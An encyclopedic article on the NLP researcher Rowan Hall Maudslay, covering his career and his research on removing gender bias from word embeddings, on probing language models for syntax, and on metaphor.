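# Rowan Hall Maudslay: career and research in natural language processing

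## Education, posts and collaborators

Rowan Hall Maudslay is a British computer scientist who works in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. He first published on gender bias in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. He then worked on how to test what information language models encode about syntax, the rules by which words combine into sentences. Since 2022 he has worked mainly on metaphor, particularly conventional metaphors, which are so common that dictionaries list them as senses of the word. Many reference lists shorten his surname, so his papers often appear as "Maudslay et al."

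### Cambridge and Zürich

The main source for Hall Maudslay's early career is an undated profile on the University of Cambridge website. He took a BA and an MEng in computer science at Cambridge, then worked as a research assistant at ETH Zürich before returning to Cambridge as a PhD student in the Department of Computer Science and Technology. As a doctoral student he was also a Bye-Fellow of Magdalene College, a title that Cambridge colleges usually give to people with some of a fellow's privileges but no seat on the governing body. The Leslie Wilson Vice-Chancellor's Scholarship funded him, and he also received an Enrichment Award from the Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence.

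For three years he was also a demonstrator, helping students through practical classes, on Machine Learning and Real-world Data, a core first-year module. In the third year he and Rami Aly were head demonstrators and reworked the course, which included moving it from Java to Python. He also demonstrated on Data Science: Principles and Practice.

The University of Cambridge describes his doctoral research as concerning people's ability to see abstract similarities between very different things, which they use in analogy and metaphor. Both are hard to study, but conventional metaphors are more accessible because researchers can collect them from dictionaries and examine them. He had previously worked on gender bias and on the interpretability of neural networks (the attempt to find out what a network has learned).

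The profile probably dates from about 2022, since the newest paper it lists is a 2022 paper on homonyms and it omits another paper he published that year. It is therefore not reliable evidence of his current position. It does not include a supervisor's name or a thesis title. Simone Teufel, a computational linguist at Cambridge, and Ryan Cotterell both wrote several papers with him, but co-authorship does not establish who supervised his doctorate.

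### Tokyo and Paris

In *Towards a Comparison of Japanese and English Metaphor* (March 2025), Hall Maudslay, Komiya and colleagues announced a project for later that year, funded by the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. They planned to compare metaphors in the two languages systematically and by computer. They wrote that earlier comparisons between languages had been qualitative and had each looked at a single pattern of metaphor.

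JSPS's *List of Fellows Selected through Open Recruitment in Japan* includes Hall Maudslay. His host was Kanako Komiya of Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology, and his research theme was "Empirical Study of Metaphors in Japanese and English using Transfer Learning". Transfer learning reuses what a model has learned from one task or language in another.

The list has no date, but two papers help show when the fellowship began. The March 2025 paper gives Cambridge as Hall Maudslay's only affiliation and does not include a fellowship in its funding. *Large-Scale Japanese Metaphor Corpus Construction* (Zhu, Hall Maudslay and colleagues, December 2025) lists Hall Maudslay at both Komiya's university and Cambridge, and acknowledges the JSPS Postdoctoral Fellowship for Research in Japan. The fellowship therefore most likely began between those two dates. Zhu and colleagues did not name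 its holder, but Hall Maudslay is the only author of the paper who is on JSPS's list with Komiya as host.

Despite its name, the postdoctoral fellowship in Tokyo may have been open to him before he finished the PhD. For the short-term version of the fellowship, JSPS's *FY2026 Application Guidelines* (2025) require a candidate either to have received a doctorate outside Japan within the previous six years or to be on course to receive one within two years of starting research in Japan. The rule may have been different when JSPS selected him.

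The Cambridge affiliation is ambiguous too. He used it on both papers above and on a third from 2025, Bond and Hall Maudslay's *Metonymy is more multilingual than metaphor*. It indicates a connection to the university but does not by itself show employment, because students, visitors and recent graduates also put a university's name on their papers. By March 2026 he was no longer listed under Cambridge. *Extraction of Japanese Conceptual Metaphors Using an LLM*, by Ganbat, Hall Maudslay and colleagues, lists him under Université Paris Sciences et Lettres, without a job title. It also acknowledges the JSPS fellowship, which suggests that he began this work in Tokyo.

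### Language models, embeddings and BERT

Much of his research, including the work on syntax and several of the metaphor papers, uses or examines language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to estimate which words are likely in a given place. After "she poured the tea into the", a good model assigns a high probability to "cup" and a very low one to "of". The program starts with random numerical settings, predicts words in real text, and adjusts the settings a little after each error.

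A program of this kind can only calculate with numbers, so it represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. The numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Training moves words that occur in similar contexts towards each other, so "cherry" ends up nearer to "plum" than to "parliament". The individual numbers rarely have an obvious meaning, so researchers work with the distances and directions between points.

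A static embedding is a function that maps each word to one point, whatever sentence the word appears in. This is simple and takes little compute, but it causes trouble with words that have several meanings. Bond and Hall Maudslay use the example of "bat", which can be a piece of sports equipment or a flying mammal. The two meanings have separate origins, one in Old French and the other in Scandinavia, yet a static embedding puts both at a single point, somewhere between the vocabulary of ball games and that of animals.

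A contextual embedding avoids this. The function takes a whole sentence and a position in it, and returns a point for the word at that position, so "bat" gets different points in a sentence about cricket and a sentence about caves.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a language model that produces contextual embeddings. Its developers trained it to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. GPT-2, another model in Hall Maudslay's experiments, predicts each word only from the words before it. BERT starts with an embedding for each word that does not depend on the sentence. Each of its layers in turn then recalculates every word's embedding using the embeddings of all the others. By the last layer, the embedding for "bat" depends heavily on whether "ball" or "darkness" is nearby. Researchers mostly use BERT to supply embeddings to other programs, and seldom to write text.

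The metaphor detector of Zhu and colleagues is one such program. To decide whether a Japanese word is metaphorical in a sentence, they run both that sentence and a text where the word has its basic meaning through a Japanese version of BERT, which gives two contextual embeddings of the word. They join the two embeddings and train a simple function to judge from the result whether the word's meaning in the sentence differs from its basic meaning. The detector reached an F1 score of 75.1 out of 100, a measure that falls when a system misses metaphors or raises false alarms. Static embeddings would be useless for this comparison because the word would have the same embedding in both texts.

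### Co-authors

The ACL Anthology is the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society in NLP. On 22 April 2026, its author page for Rowan Hall Maudslay listed 13 papers from 2019 to 2025, seven of them with him as first author.

Two of the 13 papers come from large collaborations on morphology, the way words change their form, as "walk" becomes "walked". In *SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task 0*, 28 authors reported a competition in which ten teams built systems to produce the right forms of words in 90 languages. *UniMorph 4.0* (2022), with more than 90 authors, added 66 languages to a public database of such forms. Such long author lists are weak evidence of who works closely with whom, so the table also gives the counts without these two papers.

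| Co-author | Papers in the Anthology | Without the morphology projects | Years of the remaining papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Cotterell | 8 | 6 | 2019–2021 |
| Tiago Pimentel | 6 | 4 | 2020 |
| Simone Teufel | 5 | 5 | 2019–2024 |
| Josef Valvoda | 4 | 2 | 2020 |
| Adina Williams | 3 | 2 | 2020 |
| Ran Zmigrod | 3 | 1 | 2020 |
| Francis Bond | 2 | 2 | 2024–2025 |
| James Pustejovsky | 1 | 1 | 2024 |

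If the morphology projects are excluded, Hall Maudslay's papers with Cotterell outnumber those with Teufel by one instead of three. More importantly, his work with Cotterell outside those projects stops in 2021, while his work with Teufel continues for several years after that.

Hall Maudslay's co-authors changed along with his subject. He wrote three papers with Cotterell on probing, in which researchers train a small model to predict a linguistic property from another model's embeddings. Pimentel, Valvoda and Williams also wrote the two from 2020 with them, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell wrote the third, *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), by themselves. With Teufel he wrote mostly about metaphor and word senses, including two papers in 2022 with no other co-authors. Bond and Pustejovsky joined them in 2024 for *ChainNet*, a dataset of the links between the senses of English nouns,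 and Bond and Hall Maudslay used it the next year to compare English with other languages.

Cotterell and Teufel both co-wrote the 2019 paper on gender bias with Hall Maudslay and Hila Gonen. They also both worked with Hall Maudslay and Pimentel on an entry in a 2020 competition to detect metaphors. The entry combined static and contextual embeddings in one system.

Another paper from 2020 sits between the two subjects. In *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context*, Pimentel, Hall Maudslay, Damian Blasi and Cotterell started from a puzzle about ambiguity. It is economical for a language to reuse one word for several meanings, but listeners will misunderstand unless the surrounding words make the meaning clear. The authors therefore expected more ambiguous words to occur in more informative contexts. They measured the ambiguity of a word w by the entropy of its meanings,

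H(w) = −Σ p(m | w) log p(m | w),

where p(m | w) is the probability that w has the meaning m, and the sum runs over all its meanings. Entropy is zero for a word with only one meaning. For a word with two equally likely meanings it is one bit, if the logarithm has base 2, and it grows as the number of equally likely meanings grows.

Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so the researchers estimated the entropy in two ways. One required human annotation and used WordNet, an electronic dictionary that lists each word's senses and groups synonymous senses together. The other used BERT and required no annotation, which made it practical for many more languages. As a check, they compared the BERT estimate with the number of synonyms a word has in WordNet. In English the correlation was 0.40, which is significant but leaves much unexplained. They then tested the main prediction on 18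 diverse languages. In every one, the more ambiguous a word was, the less uncertainty remained about it once the context was known. This is what one would expect if speakers compensate for ambiguity, though a correlation across words cannot prove that they do.

The Anthology page omits some of his publications, including *Interactive Bayesian Probability for Learning in Diverse Populations* (2022), in which Attahiru, Hall Maudslay and Blackwell proposed an interface for visualising probability and evaluated it in a workshop at a school in Nigeria. It also omits two of his three papers with Komiya. Masayuki Asahara of the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics co-wrote all three, and Sachi Kato of Hokkaido University co-wrote two. Hall Maudslay was first author of the March 2025 paper, which Teufel also co-wrote. Hang Zhu and Naranbuuvei Ganbat, both from Komiya's university,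 were each first author of one of the later two.

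## Removing gender bias from word embeddings

Word embeddings reproduce gender stereotypes found in the text used to train them. By 2019, researchers were reducing this bias mainly by altering either the finished embeddings or the training text. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches in *It's All in the Name* and proposed two changes to how the text is altered. They presented the work at EMNLP, a major NLP conference.

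### Direct and indirect bias

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word embeddings trained on Google News. Differences between embeddings often correspond to relations between words. For example, the difference between "man" and "king" is roughly the same as the difference between "woman" and "queen", so simple arithmetic can complete the analogy. The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". To illustrate the harm, the researchers described a hypothetical search engine that uses such embeddings to rank computer science students' web pages. If two pages differed only in the names John and Mary, it could rank John's higher.

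Gender bias in word embeddings can be direct or indirect. Direct bias is a difference in how close a gender-neutral word is to male and female words, as when "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man". Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words that arises from gender. In the Google News embeddings, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", which may be because the first two both have female associations. Such cases are hard to judge because words that share a gender association can also be related in meaning, as with "mathematician" and "geometry", which both leaned male.

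### Projection and augmentation

The remedy of Bolukbasi and colleagues assumes that most of the gender information lies along a single direction in the space. They estimated this direction from ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "man" and "woman". Any embedding v can then be split into two parts,

v = v_B + v_⊥,

where v_B lies along the gender direction and v_⊥ is at right angles to it. The length of v_B is the measure of bias. For neutral words the method deletes v_B. It also adjusts pairs such as "mother" and "father" so that every neutral word is equally far from both. Human judges found 68% fewer stereotypical analogies afterwards.

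This removes direct bias, but Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the indirect bias remains. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias, half male and half female, and used an algorithm to sort their treated embeddings into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before treatment. "Nurse" was no longer nearer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Removing one direction from a space with hundreds of dimensions leaves most distances between neutral words almost unchanged. A program that screens job applications could therefore still learn from stereotyped words to favour men, even without using "he" or "she".

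In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), Lu, Wu and colleagues changed the training text instead. Their method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds a copy of the text in which gendered words are swapped for their opposite-gender counterparts. They tested it on coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. In one system, augmentation reduced occupational gender bias by 66% with no loss of accuracy, while projection reduced it by 32%.

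Swapping every gendered word would turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth", so Lu and colleagues left a gendered word unchanged if it referred to the same person as a proper noun. This exception keeps the text sensible, but it also leaves in place any gender bias in the words used to describe named people.

### Substitution and the Names Intervention

Hall Maudslay and colleagues first dealt with the duplication. Nearly every word in an augmented corpus occurs an even number of times because every sentence has a copy, and the corpus has far fewer different words than natural text of the same length. They thought it safer to avoid these oddities, since embedding algorithms were designed for natural text.

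Their alternative, counterfactual data substitution, takes each document and, with probability 0.5, swaps all its gendered words in place. Treating whole documents prevents a person from changing gender halfway through a story. The corpus keeps its original length, so training takes about half as long as with augmentation. Tokpo and Calders (2023) noted in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* that the 2019 paper had not shown empirically that augmentation's duplicated text does any harm.

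The other change, the Names Intervention, extends the swapping to first names. The names come from US Social Security records, which list how many men and women born after 1879 have each name. The researchers took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender and plotted each name's count for its more common gender against its count for the other gender.

They then looked for the set of male–female pairs with the smallest total distance between partners. If m_i is the point for a male name and f_π(i) is the point for its female partner, the task is to choose the pairing π that minimises

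Σ ‖m_i − f_π(i)‖.

The Hungarian method, an algorithm from 1955, finds the best pairing without trying every possibility.

Paired names need to be similar both in frequency and in how strongly they are associated with one gender. If names were matched only on frequency, "Taylor", which both men and women use, might be paired with "John". A male Taylor would then become John, and any "he" nearby would wrongly become "she". If they were matched only on gender association, the very common "James" might be paired with the rare "Sybil". "Sybil" would then appear mostly in sentences that had been about men, and would replace "James" as a marker of male contexts. Some names, such as "Rose" and "Mark", are also ordinary words, so the researchers used software that recognises names in context.

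The table follows the sentence "Tom said he was an executive" through each method, supposing that Tom's partner on the list is Lisa.

| Method | Text used for training |
|---|---|
| Augmentation, swapping every listed word | Tom said he was an executive. Tom said she was an executive. |
| Augmentation with the exception for proper nouns | Tom said he was an executive. |
| Substitution with the exception for proper nouns | Tom said he was an executive. |
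| Substitution with the Names Intervention | Either "Tom said he was an executive." or "Lisa said she was an executive.", with equal probability |

"He" and "Tom" refer to the same person, so the exception prevents "he" from changing. Augmentation then pairs "he" with "executive" twice instead of once, which strengthens the stereotype it was meant to weaken. Substitution avoids the extra copy but leaves the association unchanged. If the name can change too, "executive" should occur about equally often with "he" and "she" over many such documents. The sentence also stays grammatical without coreference software.

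### The 2019 experiments

The researchers used two large corpora, Wikipedia and the Annotated English Gigaword, which is a collection of news text. They trained 300-dimensional static embeddings on the original text of each corpus and on five altered versions of it. They also tried three versions of projection.

To measure direct bias they used the Word Embedding Association Test. For a word w, a set of male words A and a set of female words B, it calculates

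s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b),

where a and b run over the words in A and B, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. A positive score means that w is closer to the male words. The test compares the scores of two groups of words, such as words for mathematics and words for art, and gives an effect size d. A d of zero indicates no bias.

On Gigaword, substitution with names reduced d for art and mathematics from 1.32 to −0.19. It reduced d much less for careers and family, from 1.74 to 1.45, and on Wikipedia clear bias remained. Projection was slightly better overall at reducing direct bias. On Wikipedia, projection with the paired names added to its word list was the best method by a wide margin.

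The results for indirect bias were the opposite. The researchers repeated the clustering test with the 1,000 most biased words and measured cluster purity on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the clusters match gender exactly. Substitution with names reduced purity by 58% to 0.420 on Gigaword and by 39% to 0.609 on Wikipedia, an average reduction of 49%. Projection with the same names reduced it by only 11% and 1%, so the longer word list alone cannot explain the improvement.

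The method did less well on a harder test. The researchers trained a classifier on the embeddings of 1,000 words, labelled with their original gender bias, and used it to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. After substitution with names, the classifier was still right 88.9% of the time on Wikipedia, compared with 50% for guessing. Clustering detects only the most obvious grouping, while a classifier can use any pattern that separates the words. Much of the gender information evidently remained, and the researchers called their method a partial solution.

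They also checked whether debiasing removed too much. A debiased embedding should still complete "boy is to girl as nephew is to" with "niece", so they tested 506 analogies of this kind.

| Error rate on non-biased gender analogies | Gigaword | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated embeddings | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| Best version of projection | 27.1% | 18.8% |

Embeddings treated with augmentation or substitution made fewer errors than untreated ones, although the difference was not always significant on Wikipedia. The two methods outperformed projection by an average of 19% across the two corpora. They only slightly reduced the embeddings' general quality. On Gigaword, substitution that included names lowered the correlation with human judgements of word similarity from 0.385 to 0.380.

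### Limits and later work

Hall Maudslay and colleagues acknowledged that swapping pairs imposes a gender binary and ignores non-binary people. Some pairs may also be counterproductive. For example, swapping "manager" with "manageress" treats "manager" as male, although the word has become neutral. "Uterus" has no sensible partner. The names came from one country, and the method required equal numbers of male and female names.

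The experiments also covered only static embeddings, at a time when BERT and other contextual models were replacing them. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, used the 2019 code to swap genders in a set of Wikipedia passages and then trained BERT further on them. They measured how much a profession changed the probability of a word such as "she" in the same sentence. For professions with mostly male workers, the average score for female words rose from −0.83 to 0.13, while the score for male words hardly changed. But they compared BERT only before and after this training, and the passages were already balanced by gender, so some of the change may have come from the passages rather than the swapping. Their measure of bias did not work for German, where nouns for professions mark gender.

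Tokpo and Calders found mistakes in text swapped using the 2019 word list. The list paired "bachelor" with "spinster" and "master" with "mistress", so a woman's degrees became "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". It also omitted "himself" and "herself". Tokpo and Calders instead trained a language model to write the counterfactual sentences, using corrected output from the 2019 method as examples.

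Their results for the two methods were closer than these mistakes might suggest. They trained classifiers on data in which they had deliberately increased gender bias, then measured the gap between men and women in the rate of correct positive predictions. For predicting occupations from biographies, the gap fell from 0.105 to 0.045 with the 2019 word list and to 0.043 with the new model. For detecting toxic comments, the gap was smaller with the old list (0.021) than with the new model (0.039). Leaving names out made the old method worse on both tasks, which is independent evidence for the Names Intervention. *FairFlow* (2024) went further by removing the need for a hand-made word list.

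*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) reviews the scientific and ethical problems with treating names as evidence of gender or race. One way to avoid binary pairs is to replace gendered words with neutral words or with phrases that include both genders, as in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (2023).

Counterfactual augmentation was still in use in 2025, when *From Measurement to Mitigation* applied it to Maltese language models. But it can damage a model's general language ability. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) found that plain augmentation reduced BERT's score for preferring meaningful sentences from 79.87 to 68.41. When they had a larger model rewrite the swapped sentences with more context, and discarded those on which BERT was most uncertain, the score was 78.67. Bias fell modestly,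 with BERT preferring the stereotyped option 59.95% of the time before treatment and 57.75% afterwards, where 50% would be unbiased. This study also dealt mainly with two genders.

Results for newer and larger models are mixed. In *Rewriting History* (2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, including Gonen, took documents that mentioned stereotyped professions and changed the pronouns to the less expected gender. They then repeated part of the original training of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on the edited text. Both models showed less bias than after the same training on the original text.

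Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, instead took trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on text they had filtered for stereotypes and balanced by swapping. The models did not consistently improve on bias tests. Görge and colleagues also criticised studies that ignore the effect of the extra training itself, a criticism that applies to Bartl and colleagues' BERT experiment. Nadkarni and colleagues got clearer results, perhaps because they had changed exactly the associations they later tested.

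By 2026 researchers were also using swaps and name pairs to measure bias in finished models. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) audited models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care, and counted how often the decision changed when the patient's gender did. Asking the models to be fair sometimes increased this rate, which rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral-Small-3.2. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) again used the US Social Security names, and had six models choose one name from a pair to fill a gap in a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, gender affected the choice more than age, popularity or race, and the models tended to choose names that were less stereotypically male.

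## Testing whether language models encode syntax

Grammarians often draw the structure of a sentence as a dependency tree, in which every word except one links to the word it depends on. In "the old dog chased a cat", "dog" and "cat" both depend on "chased", "the" and "old" depend on "dog", and "a" depends on "cat". The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Dog" and "cat" are two links apart, through "chased". "Chased" and "a" are also two links apart, although they are next to each other in the sentence.

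BERT's developers did not train it on syntax trees. To test whether its embeddings contain them anyway, researchers take sentences that linguists have annotated, compute BERT's embedding of each word, and train a small model, called a probe, to predict the annotations from the embeddings while leaving BERT unchanged. If the probe also does well on new sentences, researchers commonly infer that BERT encodes syntax.

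Hall Maudslay and his co-authors questioned this inference in three papers. In 2020 they disputed how researchers score probes and how large a probe should be. In 2021 they found that syntactic probes rely partly on the meanings of words.

### The choice of metric

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019. It estimates the syntactic distance between words w_i and w_j from their embeddings h_i and h_j:

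d_B(w_i, w_j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖.

The matrix B stretches and rotates the space and can discard some of its dimensions. The estimate is the straight-line distance between the two points after this transformation. In practice, Hewitt and Manning used the squared distance, which worked better. The probe learns only the numbers in B, so it is a very simple model.

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, compared the structural probe with a parser, a program that works out a sentence's tree. They gave the parser the same distance function and changed only the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. The structural probe's loss adds up the errors over every pair of words,

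Σ |Δ(w_i, w_j) − d_B(w_i, w_j)|,

where Δ is the true syntactic distance. The parser's loss compares whole trees. If L(t) is the sum of the predicted distances along the links of a tree t, the loss is

L(correct tree) − L(shortest tree),

where the shortest tree is the one with the smallest L of all possible trees for the sentence. The loss is zero when the correct tree is the shortest.

The researchers used two metrics. The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of the correct tree's links that also appear in the predicted tree. For both models, the predicted tree is the shortest tree. DSpr is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and true distances, so it measures how well the predictions rank pairs of words by distance.

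The two metrics can disagree. Suppose four words a, b, c and d form a chain, and a model predicts a distance of 1 between neighbours and 1.5 between all other pairs.

| Pairs | True distance | Predicted distance | Error per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–b, b–c, c–d | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a–c, b–d | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| a–d | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The shortest tree is the chain, so UUAS is 100% and the parser's loss is zero. But the structural probe's loss is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.5. DSpr is about 0.95, because the predicted distance is the same whether the true distance is 2 or 3.

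Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested both models on multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe had the higher DSpr in all nine. Each model therefore tended to do better on the metric closest to its loss. The researchers then recalculated every distance from the predicted trees, a step that would raise DSpr to 1 in the four-word example. This reduced the average gap in DSpr to 0.0006, with the parser ahead.

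The same embeddings can thus seem to contain more or less syntax depending on the probe and the metric. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively preferred UUAS because researchers already understood it well, and argued that anyone proposing a new metric should show why it is worthwhile. However, in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, Pal and Pawar (2024) found UUAS insufficient for comparing probes because it ignores how strongly a probe predicts each link.

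One reviewer of the 2020 paper objected that the parser's loss builds trees into the training, so nobody can tell whether a probe discovered them by itself. The authors accepted the point but replied that the structural probe is trained on the same trees, converted into tables of distances. The reply is fair, but the two losses test different claims. A low structural loss means that distances in the transformed space resemble distances in the tree, while a low parser loss means only that the correct tree can be recovered. In the four-word example, it can be recovered even though a and d are much too close together.

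### The size of the probe

Researchers usually keep probes simple because a powerful one might learn the task from its training data instead of revealing what the embeddings contain. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* accepts that probes need some limit on their complexity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected such limits and recommended using the best-performing probe, however complex. The two papers differ on this point even though all five people who wrote the first also co-wrote the second.

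Their argument starts from mutual information. Let T be a word's part of speech and R its embedding. The mutual information is the amount by which knowing the embedding reduces uncertainty about the part of speech,

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R),

where H(T) is the entropy of the parts of speech and H(T|R) is the entropy that remains once the embedding is known. Nobody can calculate H(T|R) exactly, because the true probabilities p are unknown. A probe supplies estimated probabilities q, and researchers can measure its cross-entropy H_q(T|R), the average of −log q for the correct answers. This equals

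H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + KL(p‖q),

where KL(p‖q) measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, on average. KL is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never smaller than H(T|R), and therefore

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R).

For English, Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy of the part-of-speech tags, H(T), at 3.61 bits, and their best probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The embeddings therefore contain at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. A simpler probe with a cross-entropy of 0.60 bits would show only that they contain at least 3.01 bits. The better probe gives the closer estimate. In these terms, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds the information in the embeddings.

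Processing a sentence cannot add information about its syntax, so BERT's embeddings cannot contain more of this information than the sentence itself. They also contain no less if every word in every sentence has a unique embedding, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from its embeddings. This would hold for any such one-to-one function, regardless of BERT's training, so a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract, but they did not define ease of extraction.

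They did propose a baseline for judging a probe's results. A control function removes some of the information in a contextual embedding. In their experiments, it kept only the word's identity, replacing the embedding with a static one from fastText, which learns embeddings from large amounts of text. The difference in cross-entropy between probes using the two kinds of embedding estimates how much information the context contributes. They tested multilingual BERT in eleven languages on parts of speech and on dependency labels, which are the types of link in a tree, such as subject or object.

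| English, in bits | Part of speech | Dependency label |
|---|---|---|
| Initial uncertainty | 3.61 | 4.48 |
| Uncertainty left with fastText | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Uncertainty left with BERT | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| BERT's gain, as a share of initial uncertainty | 4.4% | 12.2% |

On parts of speech, BERT outperformed fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In theory it could not do worse, so the negative results in other languages reflect the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. On dependency labels, BERT did better in all eleven languages, but by at most 12%, in English. These gains were small partly because fastText is a strong control. When the researchers replaced fastText with embeddings learned only from the probe's own training data, BERT's gain on dependency labels ranged from 12% to 34%.

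Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between informative embeddings and a probe that has learned the task. They rearranged the equations above into

H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q).

A low cross-entropy can result from a large I(T;R), which is a property of the embeddings, or from a small KL, which is a property of the probe. The advice to use the best probe still holds for a single set of embeddings, since I(T;R) is then the same for every probe. The ambiguity matters more when researchers compare two models, because a probe may fit one model's embeddings better.

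Zhu and Rudzicz also compared control functions with control tasks, an earlier method from Hewitt and Percy Liang in which a probe has to learn random labels. Hewitt and Liang judged a probe good if it did much better on the real labels than on the random ones. Pimentel and colleagues had objected that this penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. Zhu and Rudzicz showed mathematically that the two methods have almost the same error, and reported that the methods agreed closely in practice. But the rank correlations between the methods, across more than 10,000 probe settings, were only 0.09 to 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz considered this high because the correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy within each method were similarly low.

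Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the 2020 account to deal with ease of extraction. Ordinary mutual information assumes that the true probabilities are known. Their version measures how much the embeddings help a learner that has seen only N annotated examples, d_N:

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N).

Here both entropies are cross-entropies that use the learner's own estimates. Processing a sentence can now increase the information, because a learner with few examples may do better with BERT's embeddings than with the raw words. Embeddings can also make predictions worse. On English dependency labels, BERT and similar models had negative scores when examples were very scarce, because the probes overfitted. With enough data, and a probe flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, the measure becomes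 ordinary mutual information again, and the awkward result of 2020 returns. The useful evidence is therefore how quickly the score rises as N grows. In English it rose fastest for ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT.

### Syntax and meaning

A probe might also predict a tree from what the words mean. Given "dog", "chased" and "bone", for instance, it could ignore word order and still guess that the dog did the chasing. Noam Chomsky's sentence "colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense, which illustrates the difference between syntax and meaning.

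In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested probes on Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem. In these sentences, meaningless pseudowords replace many of the content words, as in "the spreets were glabbing a flimp". The researchers added regular endings to a list of plausible English pseudowords, which gave 1,361 different words. They then randomly substituted these for words of the same grammatical type in the test sentences of an English treebank, a collection of sentences with annotated trees, and left the trees unchanged.

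They trained the structural probe and the parser, now renamed the perceptron probe, on ordinary sentences from the treebank. The embeddings came from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. For comparison, they also probed embeddings that contained no information about the surrounding words, including fastText embeddings combined with each word's position. Two simpler baselines did not use the words themselves. Path linked each word to the next, and Majority used the most common links in training sentences of the same length.

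All three models did worse on the Jabberwocky sentences. With the perceptron probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points, although BERT was still 20.4 points ahead of fastText with positions. The structural probe's results were weaker:

| DSpr lead over the Majority baseline | Ordinary sentences | Jabberwocky sentences | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 | 53% |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 | 77% |

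GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of the Path baseline.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes were trained on ordinary sentences, so they may have come to rely on clues from meaning even if the embeddings also contained the syntax. A fairer test would train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences as well, but there were not enough pseudowords for that. A high score would not prove that a model had deep knowledge of syntax either, because these probes ignore the direction and type of each link. That leaves only 125 possible trees for a five-word sentence, some much more common than others, compared with more than a billion when directions and labels are included.

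Some of the drop was probably unavoidable. In "she ate the pizza with a fork", "fork" depends on "ate", but in "she ate the pizza with olives", "olives" depends on "pizza". Only meaning distinguishes the two structures, so even a person with perfect knowledge of English syntax could not always recover the original tree from pseudowords. Pseudowords are also unfamiliar strings of letters, which may disrupt the embeddings for reasons unrelated to meaning.

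Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, avoided unfamiliar strings by building nonsense sentences from real words. They criticised earlier datasets, including the Jabberwocky one, for not ensuring that the sentences were grammatical. For example, a verb that cannot take an object might replace one that must. Their method used only words that had appeared elsewhere in the same syntactic context. In a small evaluation, annotators judged 78% of the English sentences grammatical, compared with 36% for an older method.

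With these sentences the losses were much smaller. For multilingual BERT in English, the share of words that the probe linked to the correct word fell by 3.8 points from 74.2%. The largest fall among the five languages was 7.3 points, in Arabic. Arps and colleagues concluded that the probe does learn syntax independently of meaning. Their figures are not directly comparable with the 15.4-point drop, because the two studies used different probes, metrics and versions of BERT, and because real words keep some of their usual associations even in nonsense. But the probe did worse when the researchers matched replacement words only by part of speech, which suggests that ungrammatical substitutions explain part of the drop in studies like the 2021 one.

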